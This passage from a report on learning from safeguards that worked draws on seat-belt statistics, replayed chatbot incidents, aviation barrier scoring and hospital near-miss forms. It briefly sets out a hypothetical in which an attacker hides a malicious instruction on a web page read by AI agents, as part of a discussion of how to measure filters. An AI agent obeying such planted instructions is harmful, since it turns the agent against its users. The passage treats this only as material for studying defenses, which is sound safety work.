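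The estimate depends on the comparison group. If the developer sampled only the attacks that failed, the split would be 9,025 filtered to 200 unfiltered, and the filter would seem to cut the risk more than 28-fold. That figure is an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of risks when harm is rare, but harm is not rare on the unfiltered systems in this example.

Near-miss reports would be a poor source of controls to compare with incidents if most of the reports came from filter logs. When an attack on an unfiltered system fails, no filter logs it, so nearly all the controls would have a filter and the filter would look almost perfect.

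Even with a well-chosen comparison group, researchers can't be sure what caused a difference in outcomes. For example, companies that install filters may also have better monitoring, and researchers could then mistake the combined effect for the effect of the filter alone. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, which is a good reason to record all the safeguards in an event, not just the one under study.

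### Seat belts and paired comparisons

Leonard Evans developed double-pair comparison, a method that needs no outside control group. In *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, Evans (1986) applied it to a US government file containing only fatal crashes. The file left out every crash in which belts had saved everyone, so it had the same basic defect as a failure-only database.

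Evans's solution was to use a second person in the same car to measure exposure. Kahane (2000), in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, a report for the US road safety agency, works through the method with crashes from 1977 to 1985 in which the driver, the front passenger or both died:

| Belt use | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Driver deaths per passenger death |
|---|---|---|---|
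| Neither wore a belt | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.98 |
| Only the driver wore a belt | 288 | 589 | 0.49 |

When neither the driver nor the passenger wore a belt, they were about equally likely to die. When only the driver wore one, about half as many drivers as passengers died, so the belt cut the driver's risk of death by about 50%. The method works because an unbelted passenger's death puts the crash in the file whether or not the driver survived. The 589 passenger deaths therefore indicate roughly how many deadly crashes the belted drivers had been in. Comparing two people in the same crash also largely controls for its severity.

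Kahane repeated the calculation using belted passengers for comparison and again got 50%. For front passengers, belts cut the risk by about 41%. Evans had averaged 46 such estimates, covering both drivers and front passengers, and found a 41% reduction, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Earlier, simpler comparisons of belted and unbelted people had produced estimates of 60% or more, partly because belted people tended to have less severe crashes.

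The method then stopped working. In data from 1986 to 1999, the estimated reduction for drivers and front passengers combined jumped to 62%, from 48% in the earlier period. Older cars showed the same jump, so better belts could not explain it. Kahane attributes the change to new belt laws, which gave unbelted survivors a reason to tell the police they had worn one. Police could often see whether a dead person was belted, but survivors were usually out of the car.

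A small amount of false reporting can make seat belts look more effective than they are. In Kahane's illustration, 20 of 100 unbelted people die and 11 of 100 belted people die, so belts reduce the risk of death by 45%. If 15 of the unbelted survivors claim that they wore belts, the apparent reduction rises to 59%.

AI incidents could sometimes provide similar pairs. Suppose an attacker hides a malicious instruction on a web page that two companies' AI agents read, and only one company has a filter. Researchers could compare the harm at the two companies, then do the same for pairs in which neither had a filter. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 also involved one attacker and many targets.

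To use such events, researchers would also need records of the targets that escaped harm, which incident reports often leave out. The records would have to be accurate, and the seat belt data suggest that accurate records are harder to get once there is a penalty for lacking a safeguard. A company that suffered a serious breach will probably be investigated, but one that escaped could claim to have had a filter without anyone checking.

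### Replaying old failures

Researchers can also run recorded failures through a safeguard that was not in place at the time. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and found 68 problematic chatbot conversations with enough text to replay. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation to test for false alarms.

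They ran both sets through ten moderation systems, which are programs that flag harmful text. For comparison, they also asked three general-purpose language models to do the same job. These are some of the results:

| System | Failures caught, out of 68 | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
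| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught far more than the three commercial services above it in the table, but it also flagged 51% of the safe, corrected conversations (35 of 68). The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, but that is the share of its alarms that were false (35 of 87). This mistake is easy to make even in careful work, and it is the same kind as confusing the share of harms that had a filter with the share of filtered attacks that caused harm.

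The general-purpose models did best, but Le Jeune and colleagues had given them a list of hazard categories drawn from these incidents. They could also read whole conversations, while most of the moderation systems saw only single messages or the latest turn. All the systems date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best moderators can do now.

The low scores do not measure how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, and a filter built to catch hate speech cannot detect that a chatbot made up a refund policy. Only 15% involved intentional abuse, so the test mostly covers chatbots' own mistakes rather than attacks. Le Jeune and colleagues also caution that 68 public incidents are too few, and too dependent on what gets publicity, to serve as a quantitative benchmark.

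Replaying failures is also an unfair test of any safeguard that was already in place. If the 475 attacks that beat the filter in the invented example were run through it again, and it behaved as it did before, it would catch none of them, even though it stops 95% of all attacks. A collection of failures contains the attacks that existing defenses missed, so it is probably harder for those defenses than the full range of attacks.

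That makes replay more useful for choosing an additional safeguard than for evaluating an existing one. If a second filter caught 285 of those 475 attacks, the developer would have good reason to think it covers weaknesses in the first. This is an exception to the problem with failure-only records, because the developer doesn't need to know how many attacks the first filter stopped. The estimated catch rate could still be too high, because attackers may change their methods once the second filter is in place. The developer would also need to test the second filter on ordinary conversations to find out how much legitimate use it would block.

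### Logs of blocked attacks

Given these difficulties, a developer might instead publish a log of the attacks that its filter blocked. Such a log has the opposite defect, because it leaves out every attack that passed unnoticed. In the invented example, the log would contain 9,025 blocked attacks and no failures. If investigators later traced 95 of the 475 successful attacks, the filter would appear to fail about 1% of the time, when it actually fails 5% of the time.

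Such a log could even hide a filter getting worse. Suppose attackers find a new trick and the failure rate rises from 5% to 20%. The number of blocked attacks would fall from 9,025 to 7,600, which would look just like a drop in attacks. Likewise, the number of blocks might rise because the filter had improved, there were more attacks, or the filter had started blocking more harmless requests.

The log is like Wald's data on the returning bombers without the record that 400 had left. To find the missing attacks, the developer would need a method that does not depend on the filter, such as having people check a random sample of the answers it let through. That sample would need to be very large, because the 475 missed attacks would be scattered among perhaps millions of ordinary answers.

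## How aviation scores the barriers that remained

An investigator can work out how much protection was left at the end of a single event without counting every threat. European aviation authorities have done this since January 2021 using the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). They apply it to "occurrences", a term in European law that includes near misses as well as accidents.

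The scheme scores the risk an event posed, regardless of how it turned out. Two airliners can land undamaged and receive scores that differ by a factor of 100, because one had several barriers left and the other had almost none.

### From an event to a score

The analyst starts by choosing the worst accident that the event was likely to lead to from ten types, such as a collision in the air or on the runway, and estimating how many people it could have killed. The result is a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, E for injuries only, and A if no accident was likely. The number of possible deaths depends mainly on the size of the aircraft, but EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* also puts a small aircraft over a heavily populated area in the highest category.

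The analyst then works out how close the event came to that accident, using a fixed list of eight barriers in a fixed order:

| | Barrier | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design | Aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2 | Tactical planning | Preparation before the flight | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations, procedures and processes | Usable rules that people follow | 3 |
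| 4 | Situational awareness and action | People noticing a hazard and acting on it | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems | Alarms that work and that people obey | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | A last-moment escape | 1 |
| 7 | Protections | Anything that limits the outcome once the event has happened, including luck | 1 |
| 8 | Low energy | The equivalent of protections for milder events, such as damage on the ground | 1 |

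The analyst labels the stopping barrier "Stopped". The barriers listed after it would have had to fail next, and the analyst labels each one "Remaining Known" if they know it was still in place, or "Remaining Assumed" if they only presume so. A barrier that did not work is labeled "Failed Known" or "Failed Assumed", and the analyst may choose "Failed Assumed" with little or no information. "Not Applicable" is for barriers that had no bearing on the event.

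The analyst adds up the weights of the barriers labeled "Stopped" or "Remaining", whether known or assumed, for a sum between 0 and 18. The analyst then halves the sum and rounds up to get the barrier score, which runs from 0 to 9. A score of 0 means that nothing was left and the accident happened. The letter and the barrier score together form the risk score, such as X3.

Each risk score also has a numerical value, so that authorities can add up many events and compare, say, runway collisions with mid-air collisions. For an event of severity X with barrier score b, the value is:

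value = 10^(6 − b)

An X0 event has a value of 1,000,000, and each point on the barrier score divides the value by ten. At the same barrier score, an S event has half the value of an X event, an M event a tenth, an I event a hundredth and an E event a thousandth. Authorities can sort the scores into red, yellow and green bands to decide how urgently to act.

### A near-collision on a runway

Suppose an airliner with 150 people on board is about to land when another aircraft strays onto the runway. The pilots see it, abandon the landing and climb away. The worst likely accident was a runway collision that could have killed more than 100 people, so the severity is X.

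The pilots' awareness was the stopping barrier, which is worth 2 points. Investigators confirm that the warning system was working and would have alerted the crew if they had not noticed the other aircraft, so the system adds 3 points as "Remaining Known". They assume the pilots could still have pulled up at the last moment, which adds 1 point for late recovery. They score protections as failed because nothing would have softened a collision at landing speed. The low-energy barrier does not apply. The sum is 6 and the barrier score is 3, so the event is an X3 with a value of 1,000, in the yellow band.

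If the airport had no working warning system, the sum would drop to 3. The same escape by the same pilots would then be an X2 with a value of 10,000, in the red band. Two further versions of the event show how the scheme handles narrower escapes:

| What prevented the collision | What was left after it | Sum | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots saw the aircraft in good time | Warning system (known), late recovery (assumed) | 6 | X3 | 1,000 |
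| Pilots saw the aircraft in good time | Late recovery (assumed) | 3 | X2 | 10,000 |
| Pilots pulled up at the last moment | Nothing | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |
| Nobody noticed, and the airliner happened to pass overhead | Nothing | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

Luck earns a point in the last row because the regulation's description of protections includes "providence". The scheme gives a last-moment escape the same value whether it came through skill or pure luck, so the total doesn't show which it was, though the labels do. Neither escape can be mistaken for a safe landing, because each counts as much as 100 events of the first kind.

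### Credit, weights and assumptions

In the first version, the pilots' awareness was the only barrier that was tested and held. The warning system received more points than the pilots did, although it was never needed. That is reasonable in an estimate of how close the event came to disaster, because a working alarm behind the pilots made a collision less likely. But anyone collecting successful defenses from these records should count only the barriers labeled "Stopped". A barrier labeled "Remaining" wasn't tested in that event, so the label is no evidence that it would have worked.

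Barriers that come before the stopping barrier get no credit. In the runway case these are design, planning and procedures, which carry 10 of the 18 points. The rule makes sense because none of them kept the danger from reaching the pilots, but it hides partial successes. For example, a procedure may have required the stray aircraft to have its lights on, which helped the pilots see it sooner. The analyst cannot label that procedure "Stopped" or "Remaining", and the only labels left are "Failed" and "Not Applicable". A record meant to show how safeguards performed would need a label for those that slowed or weakened a threat before something else stopped it.

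The weights are also fixed. A warning system is worth 3 points at every airport, in clear weather and in fog, whether it misses one conflict in ten or one in a thousand. The regulation lists the weights without explaining how the Commission arrived at them. The total also doesn't account for barriers that tend to fail together. For example, fog makes it harder for pilots to notice an aircraft on the runway and to escape at the last moment, but those two barriers together still count for their full 3 points unless the analyst marks one as failed.

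Because of rounding, the same barrier can change the value by different amounts. The warning system in the example cut the value tenfold, from 10,000 to 1,000. If the investigators had scored late recovery as failed, the same warning system would have raised the sum from 2 to 5 and cut the value a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 1,000. This part of the score is therefore better read as a rough ranking than as a measured chance of an accident, although the regulation calls it "probability".

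Simulation is one alternative to fixed weights. In *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation*, Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016) start from the moment a runway incursion begins, for example when a small aircraft whose pilots are lost enters a runway on which a large one is landing in good visibility. They then model how the people and equipment involved might behave, and estimate the probability of a collision. This lets the value of a barrier vary with the circumstances, but it takes far more work than adding up eight numbers, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

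The labels for assumed barriers leave the most room for judgment. If investigators could not find out whether the warning system was working, one analyst might label it "Remaining Assumed" and another "Failed Assumed". The regulation allows both, but the first gives a value of 1,000 and the second gives 10,000. If analysts began to use one label more often, the yearly total could change even if safety had not.

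The scheme counts known and assumed barriers equally but labels them differently, so a reader who has the labels can recalculate the score using only the known barriers. In the first version of the runway case, dropping the assumed late recovery lowers the sum from 6 to 5, and the event is still an X3. In the second version, dropping it raises the value from 10,000 to 100,000. A reader who has only the final score can't tell how much it depends on the assumed recovery.

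The scores can rank reported events by how close they came to an accident. Like other incident records, though, the scores leave out events that nobody reports, so they cannot show how often a warning system fails.

### Barrier timelines in the United States

A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the area reserved for take-off and landing. The FAA rates the severity of these events from A to D, with the mildest category for incursions that have no immediate safety consequences (Stroeve, 2015). The rating does not show which barriers held.

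The first method proposed in *Safety II White Paper* (Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues, 2024) is to list the existing barriers and how they relate to each other, then place them on a timeline of an event and mark which worked and which did not. Unlike the European scheme, this method does not reduce the result to a number, and an early barrier that worked stays visible. The paper was written at MITRE, a research organization, under a contract with the FAA, though its views are not necessarily the agency's.

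Coville and colleagues drew timelines for four recent runway incursions. In each one, some barriers failed but others prevented a catastrophe. The researchers conclude that the barriers back each other up. The timelines support that conclusion for these four events, but they are weaker evidence about the system as a whole because all four ended without a catastrophe. The white paper names the loss of Comair Flight 5191 in 2006 as the last fatal runway incursion in the United States. Comparing a timeline of that accident with the other four might have shown why the barriers prevented a catastrophe in those events but not in that one.

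Their second method is a set of 18 questions about how the people involved in an event and the system around them coped with it. They applied it to a near miss at Austin's airport on February 4, 2023, and credited the crew of the arriving aircraft with acting quickly and treating safety as a shared responsibility. They suggest using a language model to search thousands of other safety reports for the same behavior, which would help show whether the Austin case was unusual.

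The third method compares work as its designers imagine it with work as people actually do it. Coville and colleagues applied it to 1,700 reports of runway incursions from October 2018 to February 2024. They used a language model to compare what people are supposed to do under FAA guidance when a barrier weakens with what people reported doing. They found that variation in human behavior often helps to cause an incursion, but is also a main reason why incursions seldom end in a fatal accident. That fits Hollnagel's view of everyday adjustments. But the reports come from people who survived and chose to file them, which probably favors accounts in which someone prevented an accident.

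Coville and colleagues advise the FAA to explore how its voluntary reporting systems could better capture what went right. Reporters would describe which barriers were in place and what people did to keep a hazard from growing. These details are very close to the safeguard fields proposed for AI incidents. Coville and colleagues hope such reports might point to the barriers that are currently most effective. The reports could show which barriers most often stop reported events, but a barrier may rank first only because it faces more threats than the others.

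They also point out that the behavior that prevented an accident may have broken a rule. They suggest that if the FAA finds some non-compliant behavior safer than the official procedure, it should promote that behavior. A pilot might reasonably hesitate to report a success if doing so means admitting to a violation. The same could happen at an AI company if, for example, a reviewer stopped an attack by looking at data that company policy put off limits.

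The white paper cites an earlier MITRE literature review that found many theoretical views of Safety-II but "few operational applications" with an immediate, positive impact for government or industry. Coville and colleagues offer their three methods as a remedy. The runway study shows that analysts can apply these methods to real events, but it does not test whether doing so makes runways safer.

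### Watching ordinary flights at American Airlines

Both the European scheme and the MITRE timelines begin with something going wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* programme, whose white paper dates from July 2021, urges airlines to study routine flights as well. Its reasoning is similar to NASA's argument that accident files leave out the flights on which pilots intervened successfully. The foundation has since added seven concept notes, which provide terms for the pressures on crews and the ways crews adapt, and several case studies, including one on the spacing between arriving and departing aircraft.

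American Airlines had already begun something similar in 2018. Its *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes how the airline's Learning and Improvement Team puts trained pilots in the cockpit to record what crews do well. Observers sort each behavior under one of four headings (learn, plan, adapt and coordinate) and then into one of 27 narrower types. *AA Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)* (Kwasny and Kerrick, 2021) lists types such as developing "what if" scenarios, cross-checking the other pilot's actions and delegating tasks to even out the workload. Observers also note the phase of flight, which pilot acted first, any outside pressure such as weather or air traffic control, and whether one behavior led to another.

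The first dataset covers 100 flights over ten months and contains 2,052 behaviors, or about 20 per flight. Coordination makes up nearly half of them and learning only 7%. An observer can hear two pilots coordinating but usually cannot see one of them learning, so the team doesn't conclude that pilots rarely learn.

Most of these records do not describe successful defenses. In 58% of them, the observer did not link the behavior to any outside pressure, as when a crew talked through a plan during a quiet part of the flight. Such habits may well make flights safer, but they do not show that anything stopped a threat. The team also excluded 110 records because they only showed pilots following standard procedures. That suits a study of how pilots go beyond the rules, but a record of safeguards should include standard procedures that worked.

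The total also depends heavily on how the team divides up what it sees. The team started its review with 1,556 records and ended with 2,052 from the same 100 flights, mainly because it split longer descriptions into separate behaviors. An airline comparing the number of good behaviors from year to year would have to be sure that the counting method had not changed.

Observers found the coding difficult. Before the team had a codebook, four observers independently coded the same two flight reports. All four chose the same type of behavior in only 27% of cases, and at least three did in 42%. At least three agreed on the broad heading more often, in 87% of cases. The team considered this surprisingly good, given that two of the four had only two or three months' experience. It then wrote a codebook with examples and set up formal training, after which reviewers had to correct only about 15%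 of the new observers' records.

The first observers came from the airline's line operations safety audit, in which pilots ride along on ordinary flights and record threats and errors. They needed about six months to get used to looking for what went well, and the team later recruited people from outside the audit. One audit observer thought that nobody could do both kinds of observation on the same flight. If that is right, a company can't expect good answers from a "what went well" box added to an existing form, at least for behavior this open to interpretation. Recording whether a filter blocked a message should be much easier.

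Even so, crews in the two programmes faced much the same conditions. Air traffic control and weather were the most common pressures in the 100 flights, as they were in more than 3,000 audit flights. The new records mainly add detail about how crews responded.

The team's most prominent finding was that crews showed more of these behaviors when the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring than when the roles were reversed. In a survey of 102 pilots, though, 38% thought the crew performed better when they themselves were monitoring, and only 14% when they were flying. Captains were especially likely to prefer monitoring. Part of the gap in behaviors comes from the coding, because over 44% of the behaviors occurred on the ground, where the captain always counts as the pilot flying, and the gap was much smaller in the air. More recorded behaviors do not necessarily mean a safer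 flight, since a crew may talk more because the flight is going badly.

Some of the clearest examples of a person catching an error came from interviews. One captain, asked about returning from leave, described getting busy and using a callout from the Boeing 777, which the captain had flown for years before changing aircraft. The first officer asked, "what was that?", and the captain realized the mistake. The error had no consequences, so it would be unlikely to appear in an accident file.

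The clearest changes were in training. The team gave the airline's check airmen, the senior pilots who train and assess others, examples of good handling of turbulence, tailwinds and abandoned landings, and went on to supply such examples regularly. It also contributed leadership examples from its interviews to the human factors class. But in 2021 the team was still asking what safety changes the airline had made using the new data, and it said procedures might change once the data had matured.

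Later company reports do not really answer that question. American Airlines (2024) describes the team's goal as finding behaviors that go beyond standard procedures and sharing them in recurrent training and classes for new captains. The same report credits the ordinary audit, which covered 568 flights in 2023, with improvements to flight manuals and training. The company's report on 2024 again credits the audit with such improvements, and describes the Learning and Improvement Team without naming any change that came from it. The report on 2025 shows that the team is still running and gathers much of its data from interviews and visits to crew rooms, but it gives no flight count for the team and names no resulting change.

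The airline may have made changes that it did not publish, and better training could prevent accidents without anyone being able to trace the improvement to a particular example. Still, after several years the public evidence shows that an airline can collect these records and use them in the classroom, but not that they have made flying safer. Other airlines seem to face similar difficulties. Samu, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Support for Resilient Performance in Part 121 Flight Deck Operations*, interviewed safety and training experts about US airlines and found gaps at nearly every stage, including gathering and analyzing the data, feeding the results back into the system, and gaining the support of managers and pilots.

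## How hospitals record what caught an error and what went well

Hospitals mostly rely on staff to write down what went well, whereas American Airlines sends observers into cockpits to see what crews do well. Hospitals use two kinds of record. A recovery field is a question on an ordinary incident form about what stopped an error before it reached the patient. A good-care record describes work that somebody admired, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

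### A question on a pharmacy form

Pharmacies in Oregon have had a recovery field on their error-reporting form since 2013. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What prevented the event from reaching the patient?* is a single question for events that never got as far as the patient. The reporter picks one of five answers:

- "Fail-safe/safeguard worked effectively"
- the person who made the error caught it
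- another member of staff caught it
- unknown
- other, with a description

The separate answers for catching your own mistake and catching a colleague's are useful, because only the second is an independent check.

The Oregon Patient Safety Commission intends the possible answers about what caught an error not to overlap, but they often will. Suppose the pharmacy's software warns that a dose is too high, and a pharmacist reads the warning, phones the doctor and corrects the prescription. The software and the pharmacist both helped catch the error. The Commission tells reporters to choose the safeguard answer in such cases, so anyone who adds up the answers will probably overstate how often safeguards work without human help.

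The question also doesn't require reporters to name the safeguard that worked or list any that failed first. It has no answer option for luck, such as when a customer never came back to collect the wrong pills. It applies only to events that didn't reach the patient, so it leaves out safeguards that limited the damage in events that did.

The reason for asking what caught an error comes from Tjerk van der Schaaf, whose model of recovery separates official barriers from informal ones. According to the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), van der Schaaf and colleagues described three goals for near-miss reporting in a 1991 overview of industry and transport. One goal, which they called modeling, was to understand how small failures grow into near misses and sometimes into harm. Analysts therefore need to know what caused the first failure and what helped people recover from it in time,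 but most incident forms cover only the causes.

In the 1990s van der Schaaf worked with Harold Kaplan and colleagues to adapt his method of classifying causes to transfusion medicine. The method suits transfusion because the wrong blood type can kill a patient, and because staff check samples and bags at several points on the way to the bedside, so they usually have more than one chance to catch a mislabeled sample.

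### Who caught the errors at Cedars-Sinai

A study at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, suggests what a recovery field could yield. Tara Cohen and other researchers there examined 288 near misses that critical care staff reported in 2024. According to the trade magazine 24x7, they identified 396 contributing factors and then looked for what had kept each event from causing harm.

Nurses accounted for 41% of the interventions, and barcode scanners, which check a drug against the patient it is meant for, accounted for 31%. Equipment or machines accounted for about 1%. In 15% of cases the researchers could not tell what had intervened. The remaining 12% or so presumably includes other people, such as pharmacists and doctors.

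Encouragingly, only 15% of the cases were unexplained, compared with 80% in the Agent Incident Registry. This is partly because hospital reports come from people who were there.

The shares are not success rates, however. If they are shares of the 288 events, nurses stopped about 118 errors and scanners about 89. The table below shows two invented situations that would produce exactly those numbers:

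| | Errors caught | Errors faced, if nurses are better | Success rate | Errors faced, if scanners are better | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 118 | 131 | 90% | 1,180 | 10% |
| Scanners | 89 | 890 | 10% | 99 | 90% |

The near-miss reports cannot show which situation is closer to the truth, because an error that no one caught reached the patient and so was not a near miss.

The sequence of checks also affects how many errors each one catches. A nurse may question a strange order hours before anyone scans the drug, which leaves no error for the scanner to catch. If nurses became more alert, scanners would account for a smaller share of caught errors even though they worked as well as before.

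Dividing the credit between the safeguard and the nurse is also somewhat arbitrary, because a scanner catches nothing unless a nurse uses it and takes the alert seriously. Under Oregon's rule, all such cases would count for the safeguard, but under a different rule many could count for the nurse.

Reporting habits could distort the shares further. Staff may be less likely to report a scanner alert they dealt with in ten seconds than a dangerous order that took three phone calls to correct. The scanner's own log would be a better source for the alerts, though it would not include errors nurses caught without the scanner.

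The "nurse" category mixes two kinds of defense that van der Schaaf kept apart. Cohen's examples of what the nurses did include routine medication checks and following up on irregular orders. A routine check is a planned safeguard that a hospital can require on every shift, while noticing that an order looks odd depends much more on the nurse's experience. To strengthen these defenses, a hospital would need to know how many of the 118 catches were of each kind.

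Even so, the shares are a decent guide to what these units currently rely on. If managers proposed cutting nursing posts because scanners now catch the errors, the study would be a good reason to look more closely first.

### Half a million incidents without harm

England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service is much larger but has no equivalent of Oregon's question. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* classifies a near miss as a type of incident. If somebody intervened in time, the reporter grades the harm as none and explains in free text how staff identified the problem and how the intervention protected the patient.

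The software supplier InPhase (2022) published a guide to the questions in version 5 of the service. Reporters choose from dozens of detailed questions about what went wrong, such as how a patient got too little blood or why the right device was not used. The questions closest to a recovery field cover when someone detected the incident and what staff did immediately to reduce the harm, but not which safeguard, if any, stopped it. Version 5 is no longer the latest, but trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other NHS services) and primary care providers still used it for about 82% of their incident records in early 2026.

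The lack of a field affects many records. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) lists 473,479 incidents with no physical harm in three months, or 64% of those with a harm grade. These incidents include cases where a patient received the wrong drug without ill effects and cases where somebody noticed the error before the patient received it. The guidance gives both as examples of no physical harm.

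An analyst would have to read nearly half a million free-text descriptions every quarter to tell which events were stopped by luck and which by a defense. A language model could do much of the sorting, but only where the reporter mentioned what stopped the event. Adding another multiple-choice question would take less work and probably be more reliable.

### Good-care records in the NHS

Anyone, including patients and the public, can also use the same service to record "good care that can be learned from". In InPhase's version of the form, the reporter describes what happened, explains how they learned of it, and suggests how the excellence could be "amplified or recreated". No question covers whether there was a threat or whether a safeguard countered it. The form does include a question about whether the event was a "Never Event", the NHS's name for a type of serious, preventable failure,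 which suggests that its designers started from the incident form.

People rarely use the good-care category. From January to March 2026, they filed 11,381 good-care records out of 829,300 records of all types, or 1.37%. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) reports 11,888 out of 855,535, or 1.39%, for the previous quarter. That is about one good-care record for every 70 incidents.

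NHS England warns that its totals measure what people record, not how safe the service is, so 1.4% is not the share of care that is good. The share of records that describe a successful defense is probably higher than 1.4%. A nurse who stops a wrong dose should file an incident, because that category includes near misses, so most of the successful defenses in the database are probably among the 473,479 incidents without physical harm.

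It is hard to tell what the NHS has learned nationally from the good-care records, because both quarterly reports count them in the first table but analyze only incidents. NHS England plans to cover the other types in future. Hospitals may be making better use of the records locally.

### Learning from Excellence

The best-studied scheme for recording good care is Learning from Excellence, which began in 2014 in the intensive care unit of Birmingham Children's Hospital in England and has spread to several other countries. Staff who see a colleague do something well fill in a short online form, separate from the incident system. The colleague receives the report by email, typically within a day. A team reads all the reports and follows up a few with "appreciative inquiry", a structured conversation about what made the success possible and how to repeat it.

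The scheme aims to encourage staff and to learn from what works, and most of the evidence concerns the first aim. In an early survey in Birmingham, 93% of staff agreed that such reports can improve morale and 87% that they can improve the quality of care, but the survey measured opinions about the scheme rather than its results.

By 2017, staff in the Birmingham unit, which had a workforce of 370, were filing 50 to 100 reports a month. The national service now receives fewer than 20 good-care records a month for each NHS trust, even assuming that trusts file all of them. A trust is usually much bigger than one intensive care unit, so either most units file very few such reports or the reports stay in local systems.

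### The antibiotic project

The Birmingham unit also tested whether the scheme changes care. Overuse of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, but doctors in intensive care have good reasons to prescribe them quickly. *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes a project called PRAISe, which aimed to cut antibiotic use by more than 5% through praise alone.

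From July to December 2017, the project team checked a sample of beds each day. When someone wrote a prescription that met the project's "gold standard", or gave a new antibiotic promptly, the team sent that person an excellence report explaining what they had done and why it helped. The team sent 554 reports and held 76 short interviews, which also produced ideas for improvements.

The first two rows below compare those six months with the same months of 2016. The others follow the unit from April 2017 to March 2018:

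| Measure | Start | Later | Did the project target it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic doses per bed per day | 2.15 | 2.01 | Yes, as the main aim |
| Doses of meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic | 0.37 | 0.30 | Yes, as a secondary aim |
| Prescriptions that met the gold standard | 46% | 73% | Yes, with praise |
| New antibiotics given within an hour of the decision | 79% | No detectable change | Yes, with praise |
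| Time of the decision written down | 47% | No improvement | Yes |
| Daily review confirmed in writing | 36% | 66% | No |
| Daily review confirmed verbally | 38% | 65% | No |

Antibiotic use fell by 6.5%, which met the target, and meropenem use fell by 17.6%. The rate of infections that patients caught in hospital did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the lower use caused harm. The drop in meropenem use is a little more impressive than it looks, because the hospital was restricting a similar drug at the time, which might have led doctors to use more meropenem instead.

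But it is hard to know how much of this came from the praise. There was no control group, and the NHS already required hospitals to cut antibiotic use every year. The results in the table also don't fit a simple effect of praise, since prompt treatment did not improve despite the praise and daily reviews improved without it. Jones and colleagues suggest that praise works when people get enough of it. Only about 30 people wrote prescriptions, and they did so many times a day, whereas about 300 were involved in recording the decision times. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also acknowledge that the reviews may have improved because staff knew someone was watching.

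PRAISe was also quite different from ordinary good-care reporting, in which staff report whatever they admire in a colleague's work. The project team chose the behavior in advance, looked for it every day and sent the reports itself. The results are therefore some evidence for targeted praise, but much weaker evidence on whether a hospital can learn from a collection of ordinary reports.

### A controlled study in Norway

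A Norwegian study comes closer to testing the ordinary scheme. Akershus University Hospital introduced Learning from Excellence in November 2022 in the unit where patients recover from anesthesia. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' answers to an annual staff survey in that unit with answers from an intensive care unit without the scheme in the same hospital. It used two surveys from before the change and two from after, with 255 responses from the recovery unit and 394 from the intensive care unit.

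They measured engagement with work, teamwork, working conditions and safety climate, which includes whether staff feel safe speaking up and discuss mistakes openly. The first three rose slightly and safety climate fell slightly compared with the other unit, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The "no effect" in the title is too strong, though. For teamwork, the odds of a positive answer rose by an estimated 34% relative to the comparison unit, but the standard error implies a 95% range from a 14% fall to slightly more than a doubling. For safety climate, the range is from a 42% fall to a 27% rise. The study is good evidence against a dramatic improvement but could easily have missed a moderate one.

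The study has other weaknesses, most of which Birkeli and colleagues discuss. The two units had different patients and staffing, and the comparison unit took on more nurses during the study. Scores were already high at the start, which left little room for improvement. The survey had no questions about learning from success, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients. The first "after" survey came only about four months into the scheme, so averaging it with the later one may have diluted any effect that took longer to appear.

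Interviews with 24 nurses and doctors from the same recovery unit help explain the result. In *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit*, Birkeli, Deilkås and colleagues (2025) found that the scheme made the working climate more positive but that most of the learning was superficial. Some staff who never received a report felt left out, and one interview theme was "Why don't I get any 'likes'?" For a time, staff read a successful event aloud before every shift, but they stopped after six months, partly because some staff felt left out.

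The reports led the unit to introduce mandatory meetings before the rounds for its sickest patients, and staff felt that this reduced everyone's workload. We count this as a real benefit, but it is one project from a scheme that had collected its first 100 reports by January 2023.

### What the wider research measured

Before these two Norwegian papers, there was little research on how well such tools work. In *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) screened 5,298 records published up to February 2023 and found 22 articles describing 16 different tools for health care. Five of the tools had no empirical evaluation. Most studies examined whether a tool gave insight into how staff really work or how it affected their wellbeing, and few examined patient outcomes.

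In "Save of the Month", staff at a British acute medical unit analyzed a case that had gone well and tried to make its key factors happen more reliably. A review reports that cardiac arrests fell by more than half. However, it gives the rates as 4.3 per 100 before and 1.1 per 1,000 after, a fall of 97%, so one of the units is probably a misprint. The result is promising, but arrests could have fallen for other reasons.

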